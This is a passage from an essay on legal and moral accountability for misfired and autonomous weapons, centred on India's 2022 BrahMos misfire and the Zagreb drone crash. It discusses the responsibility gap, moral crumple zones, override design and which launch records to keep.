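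Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. An accidental launch is normally not a war crime, so the doctrine did not apply to the BrahMos unit's commander, and India disciplined him instead. The same requirement makes the doctrine hard to apply to autonomous weapons. If a weapon with no control link selects a bus instead of a tank, there may be no crime by a subordinate, because the weapon is not a person and its crew may have followed every rule. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, for example by launching the weapon knowing it would hit civilians.

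A commander can still perform the two duties in another form. Preventing harm means testing the weapon, setting narrow limits and refusing missions in which people are likely to enter the area. Because a missile cannot be punished, the second duty means investigating, grounding the type and disciplining whoever set it up badly. A commander who keeps launching a type after learning that it has hit two buses is in a much worse position than one whose first launch went wrong.

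### The person who launched

Criminal liability usually requires that the person who launched intended the harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. The Grdelica committee applied that standard when it advised against investigating the bomber's crew. Military discipline also covers simple carelessness, but it can happen largely out of public view.

India used a constitutional power to end the officers' service at the president's "pleasure", a step the air force said it had not taken for 23 years. The air force said a court martial was "inexpedient" because other countries wanted to know practical details of the launch, and that the ordinary dismissal procedure would have exposed secrets. A working missile unit does have secrets to protect, but the decision also meant that no court martial tested the inquiry's findings. Sharma argues that its only purpose was to avoid the normal procedure.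 In *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court refused to suspend his dismissal while it heard the case. The court appears not to have published a final judgment.

### Does autonomy leave a gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a possible gap in these arrangements in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to blame an operator or maker for what a machine does only if that person understands its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so its maker can no longer predict it, its operator can no longer control it, and nobody can fairly be blamed.

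In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each wrongful death, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a weapon truly makes its own choices. Its designers may have warned users that it could choose badly, the commander's orders no longer determine whom it attacks, and the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it with a child soldier, who has enough independence to act against orders but not enough to bear the blame, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

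The crashes in Pakistan and Zagreb don't support this argument, because neither machine learned anything or chose a target. Somebody in India sent a launch command, and somebody loaded a route and a bomb into the Tu-141. Croatia doesn't know whom to blame because the recorder broke and two governments denied responsibility, not because the drone was autonomous. Governments could prevent such gaps in evidence if they wanted to.

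For weapons that do choose targets, people usually argue that responsibility moves back to those who designed, approved and launched them. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 200 launches, and an official approves it for 1,000 launches. Nobody intends any particular mistake, but the official has accepted about five and should answer for that choice. Someone who launches the weapon over a market instead of an empty airfield should answer for the location. If the weapon makes twelve mistakes, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability of twelve or more at a true rate of one in 200 is below 1 in 150. Investigators should then look at the testers and designers.

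This reply works well as long as the test results still describe the weapon in use, but less well if the weapon keeps learning after the tests, because nobody then knows its error rate. Somebody still chose to field a weapon with an unknown error rate, and Sparrow would agree that this was wrong. The remaining disagreement is whether blaming that person for taking the risk is enough when somebody dies as a result. People usually judge a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who gets home safely, so they seem willing to blame a person for the death as well as for the risk.

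A more practical worry is that responsibility spreads so thinly that nobody feels it. An official who approved a type of weapon three years earlier, a programmer who labelled some images and an officer who drew a box on a map each contributed a little, and each can point to somebody else. The school at Minab shows that this can happen without machine learning, with a missile whose target people chose.

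### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that one person takes all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, she argues, the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even when that operator had little control. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Confusing instruments and automation played a large part in both, but much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

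Sharma's account fits this description. He says he had no specific duty to connect or disconnect the missiles. According to NDTV, he also says in his petition that he had no training for the tasks the inquiry blamed him for neglecting. Pakistan made a similar point for its own reasons, accusing India of hiding systemic failures behind individual human error.

The case against calling Sharma a crumple zone is fairly strong too. The air force says everything happened inside the launcher in his presence, so he could have spoken up. The government also dismissed the unit's commander. If the crew did dismiss a red warning about a live weapon, they were not helpless victims of a bad design. Whether the blame was fair to Sharma depends on what the procedure required of him and what he could see, and deciding that would require the full inquiry report.

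India's Supreme Court has since ruled on unequal punishment in an unrelated case. According to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court orders farewell for IAF officer dismissed in 1993*, it set aside the dismissal of a squadron leader over a civilian driver's death in the desert. His commanding officer, whose instructions were part of the same events, had received a much lighter punishment. The court held that singling out a subordinate who acts on a superior's wrongful order violates the principle of equality. In the BrahMos case, the unit's commander and his subordinates received the same penalty, but the visiting air commodore was not dismissed. The ruling would help Sharma only if he could show that the air commodore gave or approved the order, and the air force denies that he did.

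### When an override makes accountability worse

A badly designed override can create a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. If an army launches weapons that search for their own targets with no control link, and 100 of them attack the wrong object, investigators have to look at the planners, the testers and the officials who approved the weapon, because nobody else was involved.

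Now suppose the army adds an abort button and one officer who watches ten weapons on a screen, with 20 seconds to object to each attack. If the officer catches one mistake in twenty, the button prevents five of the 100 wrong attacks. In the other 95, the record shows that an officer had the power to stop the attack and didn't use it. The planners now have somebody to blame for nearly all the remaining failures, and less reason to fix the weapon.

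Armies should still include the button, since five prevented attacks are worth having. But investigators should blame an operator for not intervening only if the operator had a working command, enough information to see the mistake, enough time to act and the authority to do so. If any of these was missing, the investigators should ask who designed the job that way. At Zagreb, there would have been little reason to blame a Croatian officer who had seven minutes and no warning from Hungary.

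### What to record when nobody is steering

When nobody is flying an aircraft, investigators have no pilot to ask what happened, so they depend on records. Most of the useful records date from before take-off.

| Record | What it should contain | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings | Route, search area, time limits, target types, response to a lost link, software version | Whether the Tu-141 flew its stored route or strayed from it, and why the BrahMos turned towards Pakistan |
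| Approvals | Who ordered the mission, who changed it, what information they had and when somebody last checked the target | Who changed the Indian demonstration from one missile to three, and whom the commander told |
| Launcher log | State of the connectors, warnings shown, who dismissed them and when | Whether the BrahMos crew overrode a red warning |
| Flight log | Position from several sensors, quality of satellite signals, commands received, state of the link | Whether jamming, a wrong setting or a fault sent a drone into Estonia or Poland |

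The flight log is the hardest record to protect, as the broken recorder in Zagreb showed. A weapon that destroys itself in its attack will usually destroy its log too. It can transmit the log during flight only if it has a link, and the transmission may reveal its position. Launch settings and approvals are easier to protect because they can stay on the ground. An army that keeps a sealed copy of every mission file can compare it with where the weapon landed, even when the wreck contains nothing useful.

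Satellite signal quality should have its own log entry because operators can easily use enemy jamming as an excuse. A spoofed drone may record a smooth but entirely false track. If its motion sensors recorded the flight independently, the two tracks would diverge where the false signals began, which would be good evidence that the operator had sent the drone somewhere else.

Someone outside the unit that made the records also needs to see them. India first blamed the equipment and later three officers. Its inquiry heard 16 witnesses, but Pakistan saw none of the evidence and had no reason to trust the conclusion. A 1991 agreement already commits each country to investigate accidental airspace violations promptly and send the results to the other's air force, although it was written for aircraft. Extending it to missiles and drones, and requiring each country to share the stored route and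 flight track, would reveal little about how a missile works.

Governments had little incentive to negotiate such a change after the BrahMos accident. The Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement* argues that the misfire never became serious enough to force India and Pakistan to adopt a new policy. Yet The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that an Indian government lawyer told the Delhi High Court the accident "could have led to a situation of war".
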